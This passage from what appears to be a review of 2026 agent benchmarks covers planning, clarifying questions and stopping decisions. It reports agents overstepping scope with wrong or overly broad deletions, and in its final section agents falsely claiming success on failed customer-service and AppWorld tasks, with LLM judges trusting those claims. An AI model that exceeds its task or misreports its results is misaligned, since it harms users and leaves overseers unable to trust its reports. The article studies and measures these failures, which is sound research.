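The models did best where a plan repeats a simple routine, as in Childsnack and Spanner. They lost heavily in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up sampling, photography and transmission, and in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A simple routine also works in Miconic, where an elevator can fetch passengers one at a time. All three classical planners solved all 45 Miconic tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36. This may be mostly because the plans can be very long and a single mistake makes a plan invalid. Even so, GPT-5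 wrote one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

### What scrambling still costs

With scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks instead of 245, GPT-5 solved 152 instead of 205, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 93 instead of 157. So these models still get some help from the names' meanings, though Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, needs little.

In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identifies scrambled Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. Recognition may help with particular tasks, but it can't account for the model's score on the scrambled tasks as a whole. If it did, the model should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead it lost seven in each group, going from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't.

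Other models remain much more sensitive to renaming. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the relations in Blocksworld problems, all solvable in at most 12 steps. As the share rose from none to all, the proportion of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5 percent to 40.0 percent. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions that weren't possible at that point, but it never refused a problem. The renaming left every shortest plan unchanged, so the problems themselves had not become harder.

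Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for much longer on the scrambled problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 *tokens*, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Even without scrambling, planning with a language model takes far more computing resources than classical planning. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory just to run, and Corrêa and colleagues say the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. For a company with thousands of delivery problems already written in PDDL, a classical planner is still the obvious choice.

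There appear to be no published results on these tasks for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, which are all newer than the models in the table. Scores were rising quickly, so 245 is better treated as a minimum for late 2026 than as the current level.

### Shortest plans

A valid plan can still be wasteful. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch, even where it could have kept part of a stack. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested how often an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, finds the shortest plan. They designed most of their problems so that a formula gives its length:

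$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

T is the set of goal blocks, which must end up in a new tower, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b. Each covering block takes two actions to move, one to lift it and one to put it down. Each goal block after the first takes two more, to pick it up and stack it. In the smallest problem with all dimensions growing, one goal block lies under seven others and the second under three, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

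| Problems | Number | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block, ever higher towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| One goal block per tower, ever more towers | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks all growing | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Two goal blocks per tower, ever more towers | 50 | 18 | 5 |

The paper's abstract describes the model as tracking the optimal plan length with "near-perfect precision". That holds for most of the plans that worked in the first three sets, where 38 of 43 were as short as possible, but not for the model's overall record, since it failed most of the problems. Many of the problems were enormous, with towers of up to nearly 1,000 blocks, and some failures were complete breakdowns, such as a 16-step plan for a problem that needs 1,614 steps.

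The last row suggests how the model gets its short plans. When each tower holds at most one goal block, the shortest method is to move the blocks above it onto the table and then build the new tower. When a tower holds two goal blocks, the solver can save actions by moving some of them straight onto the growing tower. Gemini 3 Pro mostly missed this shortcut, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent too long. It seems to have a good routine that is optimal on the easier sets, rather than a general ability to find the shortest plan. The routine doesn't depend on knowing about blocks, since the model solved about as many problems when Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the first three sets as abstract puzzles about moving nodes in a graph.

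LAMA solved only 24 of the 174 problems, but it had 60 seconds for each, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. They say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when a plan must be the shortest possible. *LeanPlan* (2026) has a model write guidance for a classical planner instead of the plan itself.

### Long plans and small slips

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all of the foresight that Sokoban normally demands by putting one box in a straight corridor, with the player at one end and the goal at the other. The player only has to keep pushing in the same direction the right number of times. The corridors were drawn in text characters, in four orientations, and ranged from 5 to 100 squares long. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss 120B each attempted every corridor eight times. Accuracy dropped sharply on corridors that needed more than about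 25 to 30 moves.

Monti and colleagues blame counting. If a model has a small chance *p* of losing its place at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length ℓ is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) \approx (1-p)^{\ell}$$

With *p* at 2 percent, the model succeeds 82 percent of the time over 10 squares, 55 percent over 30 and 13 percent over 100. Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly, because GPT-5-mini often told the planner the wrong corridor length, and the planner then correctly solved a different puzzle.

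Language models can plan more than 30 moves ahead, as the plans of several hundred steps in the Corrêa study show. The corridor tests used GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, and language models struggle to count long rows of identical characters. A PDDL task usually names every square, so the model doesn't have to count them. But small errors still add up in other kinds of task, so any agent that makes slips and doesn't check for them will fail on a long enough job, however simple each step is.

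Checking single steps may also be a different skill from seeing where they lead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions about PDDL problems to 11 open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The answers fitted best with two separate abilities, whose success curves multiply:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

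The first ability is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging which states any sequence of actions could reach, and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, a model with a 95 percent chance on the first and a 30 percent chance on the second gets only about 29 percent of questions that need both right. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely improved the second. It is unknown whether frontier models have the same weakness. An agent with this weakness would struggle to recognise when a goal is impossible, which is one of the conditions under which Cohen and Levesque allow it to give up.

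### When the problem leaves facts out

In all these tests, somebody has already done much of an agent's usual work. The goal is complete, the list of actions is correct, the starting state is known, and nothing changes while the plan runs. In the price job, the agent would have no PDDL file, so it would first have to discover which tables exist, which programs read them and whether the new database accepts writes.

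*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans automatically, but agents have to look up the facts themselves. An agent plans a multi-day trip minute by minute or fills a shopping cart at the lowest total price. It has to query databases to learn, for example, that a museum is closed on Tuesday or that a flight has two seats left. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. A task counts as solved only if everything in the agent's plan is right.

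Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the corrected March 2026 leaderboard for Qwen's *DeepPlanning* with 58.9 percent, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 48.2 percent. GPT-5.2's shopping score rose from 54.2 to 61.4 percent after Qwen revised some tasks and fixed errors in the answer key.

GPT-5.2 got only 35.0 percent of the trips entirely right, although it averaged 88.5 percent across eight aspects of feasibility, such as opening hours and costs, and met all the traveller's personal requests 83.3 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get about 31 percent of trips entirely right (0.885⁸ × 0.833), so its low score is roughly what scattered errors would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower on both parts, 86.1 and 80.3 percent, but got 61.5 percent of trips entirely right, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer trips. That is much better for a traveller,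 since one missed connection can ruin a trip.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed runs by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors were in fitting the whole plan together, such as scheduling overlapping activities or choosing a poor combination of coupons. The model also broke constraints it could have found in the data, for instance by booking four people on a flight with two seats left. Those are planning errors, but a PDDL task would have stated the number of seats at the start.

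*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can't see all their tools. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent has to search for as it works. Every task needs at least five different tool calls, and the agent has to work out the intermediate steps itself. Without any deliberate disruption, GPT-5.4 solved 51.90 percent of the tasks.

An agent that lacks facts can either explore first or guess and correct itself. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 floor plans of nine rooms. The agent knew which room held a coin but not how the rooms connected. Cautious agents planned only through connections they had seen, while bold agents guessed the rest and planned the whole route. Both kinds solved similar shares of the problems. Without hints, bold agents made only slightly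 fewer calls to the model and many more failed moves. When they were given statistics, for example that one room lies west of another 83 percent of the time, they needed about 40 percent fewer calls than the cautious agents, though their moves still failed more often.

Some of the bold agents wrote their guesses into a PDDL file for a classical planner and treated likely connections almost as facts. This did little harm here because the statistics were accurate. The study recommends boldness where an agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo a mistake, and caution where failure would have serious consequences. In the price job, a wrong guess about a column name during the copying would only cause one command to be rejected, but the same guess while switching the shop over could leave customers with products that show no prices.

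## Tests of unstated requirements and of when to ask

When instructions leave something out, an agent can infer it from context or ask. Suppose the old price table has two price columns and the manager never said which one is current. The agent could read the checkout code to see which column the shop uses, which takes a few extra steps, or it could message the manager, which interrupts a person.

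### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong guess times its cost is greater than the cost of interrupting. Say a question takes five minutes of the manager's time, and the agent has a 20 percent chance of picking the wrong column. The right choice then depends on what the agent is about to do:

| Next step | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss at 20% | Ask if the chance of error is above |
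|---|---|---|---|
| Copy prices into a table nothing uses yet | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 50% |
| Switch the shop over | 300 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.7% |
| Delete the only copy of the old prices | 6,000 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 0.08% |

The agent should copy without asking, because the manager can easily correct a mistake. It should ask before deleting the old prices, even if it is 99.9 percent sure, because nobody can undo the deletion.

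In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference. When the user can correct an action afterwards, acting also provides information and often no correction is needed, but when the action is final, a correction comes too late. They tested several methods on ambiguous questions, both with the first answer final and with corrections allowed. Only the method that calculated the value of a question needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were allowed. They also found that GPT-5.4-mini, with ordinary prompting, asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low.

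The simple rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version without that assumption. The agent should ask question q if

$$\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b) > c$$

Here b is what the agent currently believes, and V(b) is the expected value of its best action given those beliefs. b<sub>y</sub> is what it would believe after hearing answer y, and c is the penalty for asking. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same action. Dong and colleagues tried the rule on tasks that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a patient, worth 10. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

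As with checking, an overconfident agent will guess too often under either rule. Whether to ask also depends on other people's needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with other tasks, but an agent with other work to do loses little by asking early and carrying on while it waits. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that in a long task, the value of an answer should also depend on when it arrives. Learning which column is current doesn't help much after the shop has sold goods at the wrong prices.

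### Requirements an agent can discover

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested whether agents meet unstated requirements when they can look around but can't ask. Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone and fall into four groups:

- In 70, the context changes what a request means. Someone who silences their phone for a medical appointment may still need emergency contacts to get through.
- In 56, an obvious action would do serious or permanent harm, such as deleting old files that have no backup.
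- In 46, the agent has to protect private information, for example by removing internal comments about pricing before forwarding an email thread.
- In 33, the agent has to adapt to someone's needs, such as larger text for a user with poor eyesight.

In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Stereo sound sends a different channel to each ear, so the phone's Mono Audio setting, which mixes the two channels, also has to be on. The phone's balance is at 0.85, far to the right, which would leave one person with much quieter sound. Changing the Mono Audio setting also pauses the podcast.

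GPT-5 passed in eight steps. It listed the audio devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which device was connected and switched to the new pair. It then read the audio settings, turned on Mono Audio, moved the balance to 0.5 and restarted the podcast. Together, 11 models turned on Mono Audio in 89 percent of their attempts, but in only 11 percent did they also centre the balance.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone in this test, working from a text file that lists the devices, their settings, the available actions and rules the agent can't see, such as the podcast pausing. It returns the result of each action and updates the settings. It never sees the pass conditions, which GPT-5.2 checks at the end. Simulating the phone makes new scenarios easy to write, but the simulation isn't perfectly repeatable. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter repeated identical actions, the full response matched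 93.3 percent of the time. The 98.6 percent consistency they cite measures only whether the same kind of action changes the same settings.

Of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 44.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5 percent and the best open-weight model in 27.3 percent. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 percent of the individual requirements in a scenario, so it often met most of them and missed one. Raising the reasoning effort changed the scores of the six models tested by between −3.4 and +1.5 points. All the models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

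Agents often failed because they acted without checking first. In scenarios where sound or video was playing on another device, 73 percent of attempts failed because the agent changed the phone's settings without checking where the content was playing. When one user wanted captions during a lecture, most agents turned them on for the phone, although a single query would have shown that the audio was going to an Apple TV with its own caption settings.

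The 48.3 percent shouldn't be read as a success rate for everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used a language model to rework each draft scenario until the model attempting it failed or it reached a limit on revisions. They then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, which excluded requests that every model handled well.

### Guessing which thing to change

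An agent may also lack information that it cannot find by investigating. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. For each kind, they held constant the environment, the tools and the one action that counted as safe, and changed only the wording of the request. The wording varied in how clearly it stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether it described the surroundings as contained or as shared production systems (two levels). This gave 32 versions of each request, or 2,208 in total. Requests with the most precise wording for the target name one exact item, while those with the least precise might say "the old one" when several items fit.

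An agent *oversteps* if it acts on the wrong object or does more than the task needs, for instance by running a broad deletion command where a narrow one would do. A program detects this by comparing the system's state before and after the run.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
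| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

Agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a range of 55.8 to 67.8 percent, which covers only runs in which the agent acted.

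DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, mainly because it acted in 83 percent of runs. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, it had 15.4 more safe successes and 19.3 more oversteps per hundred runs. If we ignore the value of Haiku's questions, DeepSeek-v4 is the better choice only if the benefit of a safe success is at least 1.25 times the harm of an overstep. That could be true when an agent is clearing a build cache, but is very unlikely when it is deleting production data.

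An unclear target reduced safe success the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 67.9 percent with an exact target to 8.6 percent with the vaguest one. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not often enough to prevent the drop.

By the ask-or-act rule, agents should also be much more reluctant to act when a mistake would affect a shared production system. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs in contained settings and 64.0 percent in production settings. Only the wording differed between the two, so an agent that inspected the environment and found it unchanged may have had some reason to discount the wording. The small gap still suggests that these agents gave hardly any weight to the harm a mistake could do. Ji and colleagues had also switched off the confirmation prompts that normally appear before an agent runs a risky command,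 so the results don't predict accident rates under supervision.

### What asking recovers, and what it costs

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took long tasks that agents could make good progress on and removed one or two pieces of information from each. A piece could be the goal, a constraint, the location of an input, or background knowledge. The team then ran agents on the shortened tasks to see how much each gap mattered. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if agents reliably filled it in. They discarded cases where the cut had produced a different task. For example, if the original task specified users aged 18 to 34, cutting the age range leaves "Find all users", which is a valid request on its own.

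The final set has 285 tasks from three existing benchmarks. Agents attempted each task three times without help and three times with a tool for asking questions of a simulated user that had the full original instructions. On 100 tasks that involve using a range of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original at least once in three attempts. With information missing, it solved 47 percent without help and 78 percent when it could ask questions. The size of the drop depends on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, half of which were outcome-critical. The recovery is more informative. It was incomplete even though the simulated user had all the information the agent needed. Pu and colleagues suspect that poor questions were the reason, and the most common fault they found was packing several questions into one.

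Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of trials and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve. On the software-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions.

In another experiment, Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The gain here is in the average share of each task that the agent completed:

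| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions recovered the equivalent of about 50 whole tasks, or one task per 2.5 questions. The next 62 recovered one task per three questions. Going from 186 questions to 266 recovered only about seven more tasks, at almost twelve questions each. If each question takes five minutes, those last 80 are worthwhile only if a finished task is worth about an hour of the user's time. Some of that last gain could be chance, because it is so small.

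A score for asking should therefore penalise both silence and pestering. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines precision P, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall R, the share of missing facts that the agent obtained:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a task has three missing facts. An agent that asks 50 questions, only three of them relevant, and obtains all three facts scores 0.11. An agent that asks two relevant questions and misses the third fact scores 0.80. However, the score weights every missing fact equally. If the third fact was which database holds the only copy of the prices, the second agent saved 240 minutes by asking fewer questions but risked a loss of 6,000.

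### How the harness changes the result

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Each model attempts every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the original task and obeys all of its original constraints, including any removed from the request.

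| Version of the task | Completed | Succeeded | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when a constraint was missing. That makes sense because an agent without a goal soon gets stuck, but one that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the task without noticing anything wrong.

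The zero in the last row mostly reflects how Huang and colleagues wrote the requests. In their scheduling example, the complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data. The version with the constraint missing drops the ban and the warnings. It also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful, so an agent that opens the files is doing what the request suggests.

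How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6 percent of runs with a gap, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. Nobody answered the questions, so a run that stopped to ask normally counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This moves NullClaw from 2.3 points behind the Codex harness to 6.4 points ahead. The estimate probably favors agents that ask, since it assumes every question would bring back all the missing information. Ji and colleagues also found that Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and they suspect this is because Codex makes asking an explicit option.

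The best harness also depends on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average success on tasks with missing information by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the best result of all 20 model-harness pairings, at 30.6 percent, although NanoBot was the worst harness on average. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked highest on tasks with complete information but lowest when information was missing.

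### Shared expectations or the author's taste

Someone has to decide what a request leaves unsaid, so an agent may fail such a test only because it disagrees with the test's writer. This problem is most serious in *Implicit Intelligence*, where agents can't ask questions. Two independent experts reviewed each scenario and had to agree that an agent could discover the requirement and that it wasn't the writer's personal quirk. At least one model also had to pass, which shows that the requirement could be met but not that most users would expect it. Reworking scenarios until a model fails could also make the requirements more obscure.

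Some of the scenarios look debatable. In the AirPods example, a user with weaker hearing in the right ear might have set the balance to 0.85 on purpose. The pass conditions require the agent to centre the balance but not to restore it afterwards, yet other scenarios penalise agents for not restoring a user's settings after a temporary change. In another scenario, a phone in Kenya is set to Swahili, which its live captions don't support, and the agent is supposed to choose British English for the captions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that this may test knowledge of iPhones, and that their scenarios reflect their own perspective and may not suit every culture or age group. Surveying ordinary phone users would be a better check than asking two more experts.

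The operations study depends less on the task writer's taste. Ji and colleagues based every task on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, such as the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017. An agent doesn't need to share the writer's taste to see that, when several branches fit the description "the old one", it should find out which one is meant before deleting anything. Ji and colleagues accept that the smallest necessary action is debatable for a few tasks, and that an agent may sometimes take a reasonable alternative that their program doesn't credit.

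Pu and colleagues avoid most of the problem by taking the missing information from the original task. Their trials show that the result changes when this information is missing, and an agent that can't work it out can ask for it. AM-Bench also uses the original task as its standard, but that doesn't mean an agent can discover a deleted constraint, as the scheduling example shows.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores agents' questions without human judgement. The agents help people make operational decisions with incomplete records, and a mathematical solver computes exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. This shows whether a question was worth asking, at least for decisions that can be written as a mathematical problem. Some unstated considerations, such as how much customers would dislike finding a shop closed on a Saturday, are harder to express that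 way.

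## Tests of knowing when the work is finished

An agent that plans well and asks the right questions still has to decide when to stop and what to tell the person who gave it the job. Suppose a grader finds only 30,000 of the shop's 50,000 rows in the new price database. The agent may have stopped with most of its steps unused or run out of them, and it may have told the manager about the missing rows or reported that the migration was done. The agent fails the test in every case, but the manager will only look for the missing prices if the agent mentioned them.

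### Goal, timing and report

To tell these cases apart, a tester has to check whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stopped at the right time, and whether its report was true. A pass rate normally measures only the first.

| Outcome | Goal reached? | Timing of the stop | Report | Example from the price job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct success | Yes | Right | True | All the rows are in place, and the agent stops and says so |
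| Honest failure | No | Right, if it could do no more | True | The new database is read-only, and the agent stops and explains why it copied nothing |
| False success | No | Usually too early | False | The agent reports a finished migration with 20,000 rows missing |
| Premature stopping | No | Too early | True or false | The agent stops at 30,000 rows although it could have copied the rest |
| Missed stop | Yes | Too late or never | Late or missing | All the rows are in place, but the agent keeps recounting them until its steps run out |

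Some of these failures overlap. An agent that stops after 30,000 of 50,000 rows and reports success has both stopped prematurely and reported a false success. If it reports that 20,000 rows remain, it has still stopped too early, but the manager knows how much work is left. An agent can also finish the job and wrongly report failure, though this seems to be rare.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, write the two timing errors as conditions that a program can look for in a trajectory. A run has a premature termination if

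$$\neg\,\text{goalMet}\big(\text{output}_{\text{last}},\ \text{endReq}(H)\big)$$

Here H is the whole history of the run, endReq(H) is the set of requirements for ending it, and output<sub>last</sub> is the agent's last output. A language model decides whether goalMet is true. A run has a termination miss if

$$\exists\, n_f \in N_{\text{output}} :\ |N_{\text{post}}| > 0\ \wedge\ \text{continued}(n_f, N_{\text{post}})$$

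This means that the agent gave a final answer n<sub>f</sub> and then took more steps (N<sub>post</sub>), which a language model judges to be further work.

Both conditions depend on what the agent wrote, not on what is in the database. A confident last message that covers every requirement could pass the first test even if rows are still missing. An agent that copies everything but never gives a final answer has no n<sub>f</sub>, so it can't have a termination miss, although this is a missed stop in the table above. The first condition also covers runs that a step limit cut off, where the agent never chose to stop.

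In the extreme case, an agent that misses its stopping point can run forever. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as one that keeps triggering costly actions with no effective limit. In one example, the harness keeps calling the model as long as each response includes another web search request.

### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In tau2-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and a program compares the final state of the company's systems with the state the task required. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous.

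| Setting | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The 36 percent is the chance that a failed run ends with a claim of success, and the 6 percent is the chance that any given run both fails and ends with such a claim. A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know instead how likely such a message is to be false. Advani doesn't count how many successful runs ended with a claim, but if all 8,146 did, about 7 percent of the claims were false. For the airline and the shop, the figure would be about 12 percent.

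False successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read Qwen's reasoning and found mostly explanations of why the action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

Advani labelled the failures by searching each agent's last message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" and "you're all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. A message with both or neither was labelled ambiguous. A person read 200 of the labelled runs and agreed with the label in 91.5 percent of them.

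This method can mislabel a true statement. If a customer asks for a refund and a change of address, and the agent makes only the refund and truthfully says so, the run counts as a false success. The grader can also be wrong. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed runs from a related banking test and found tasks that no correct agent could pass. Neither problem is likely to account for all 616 cases, but some of them may be less serious than the term "false success" suggests.

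A stronger objection is that the phrase search might have produced some of the apparent false successes. Advani answers it with results from AppWorld, a test where agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 percent.

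The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the percentage again depends on which runs are counted. Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success", as well as runs that stopped without writing anything. The two remaining designs had 1,042 such runs, and counting them as failures lowers the share to about 49 percent. But about 71 percent of all the success entries from these two designs were false, ten times the estimate for customer service, largely because these models failed so many more tasks.

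The share of failures that were false successes was highest on the easiest AppWorld tasks, at 88.2 percent, compared with 70.1 percent on the hardest. It was also higher with Spotify (94.5 percent) than with Amazon (65.2 percent). Advani suggests that agents find it harder to overlook an order they haven't placed.

### The telecom exception

In the telecom tasks, the customer can also act on the system. The agent might ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the customer's phone then shows whether the connection works. If the agent falsely said "your data is back", the phone would immediately show otherwise, which may be why only 15 telecom failures were false successes.

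However, telecom is the only one of the three settings with this arrangement, and it differs in other ways. The agents solved 89 percent of its tasks, compared with 78 percent elsewhere, and the work is troubleshooting instead of refunds and bookings. The search phrases suit refunds and bookings better, so they may have missed some false claims about phones. Missed claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because the share would be only 21 percent even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success.

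The best test would be to run the same telecom tasks with and without a customer who can check the result. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a telecom run with no customer in which the agent measured a speed of 27.5 megabits per second and declared the task done, although it needed at least 200. One run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the customer may have been preventing the agent from declaring unfinished tasks done.

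### Why language model judges missed it

A company that can't check every database entry might have an LLM judge read its agents' trajectories. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on how well they could tell false successes from true ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random true success:

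$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_F = s_T)$$

Here s<sub>F</sub> is the score of the false success and s<sub>T</sub> is the score of the true one. If two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

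The highest score for any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the complete task specification, which the agent didn't have.

The main reason seems to be that judges believed what agents told them. They rated failed runs as considerably more complete when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.576 when it could see the last message. The prompts may also have lowered some judges' scores, since Advani told them to answer with only a single line, which left ordinary models no room to reason about the run. But DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, did no better.

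Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld. This is weak evidence against them, because all 200 runs in that test had failed. The judges were asked whether each task was complete, but the score measured whether they rated false successes as worse than honest failures. A perfect judge would have rated every run as an equally certain failure and scored 0.5.

Judges do better on other tests. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge on each of five sets of phone tasks judged 88 to 95 percent of runs correctly. Those sets probably include many failures that are easy to see in a screenshot, while the AUROC scores from Advani's customer-service test compare successful runs only with failures that ended in a claim of success.

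Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simple support desk, so every faulty run had a clean twin. When the fault didn't change the agent's final reply, a judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't tell the faulty run from its clean twin, because its input was identical for both. It still flagged 34 to 76 percent of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. When the same judge saw every step, it flagged faulty runs at a rate 69 percentage points higher than clean ones. When Mohammadi told it to check each step, it separated the two perfectly.

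A judge can catch a false success if it has the evidence and checks it. Catching one was much easier at Mohammadi's support desk, where each run had at most one artificial fault, than in tau2-bench. Advani told judges to go through a run turn by turn, but this didn't help much.

### Simple detectors

Advani also trained simple classifiers on runs with known outcomes. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn which combinations are associated with false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in the training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

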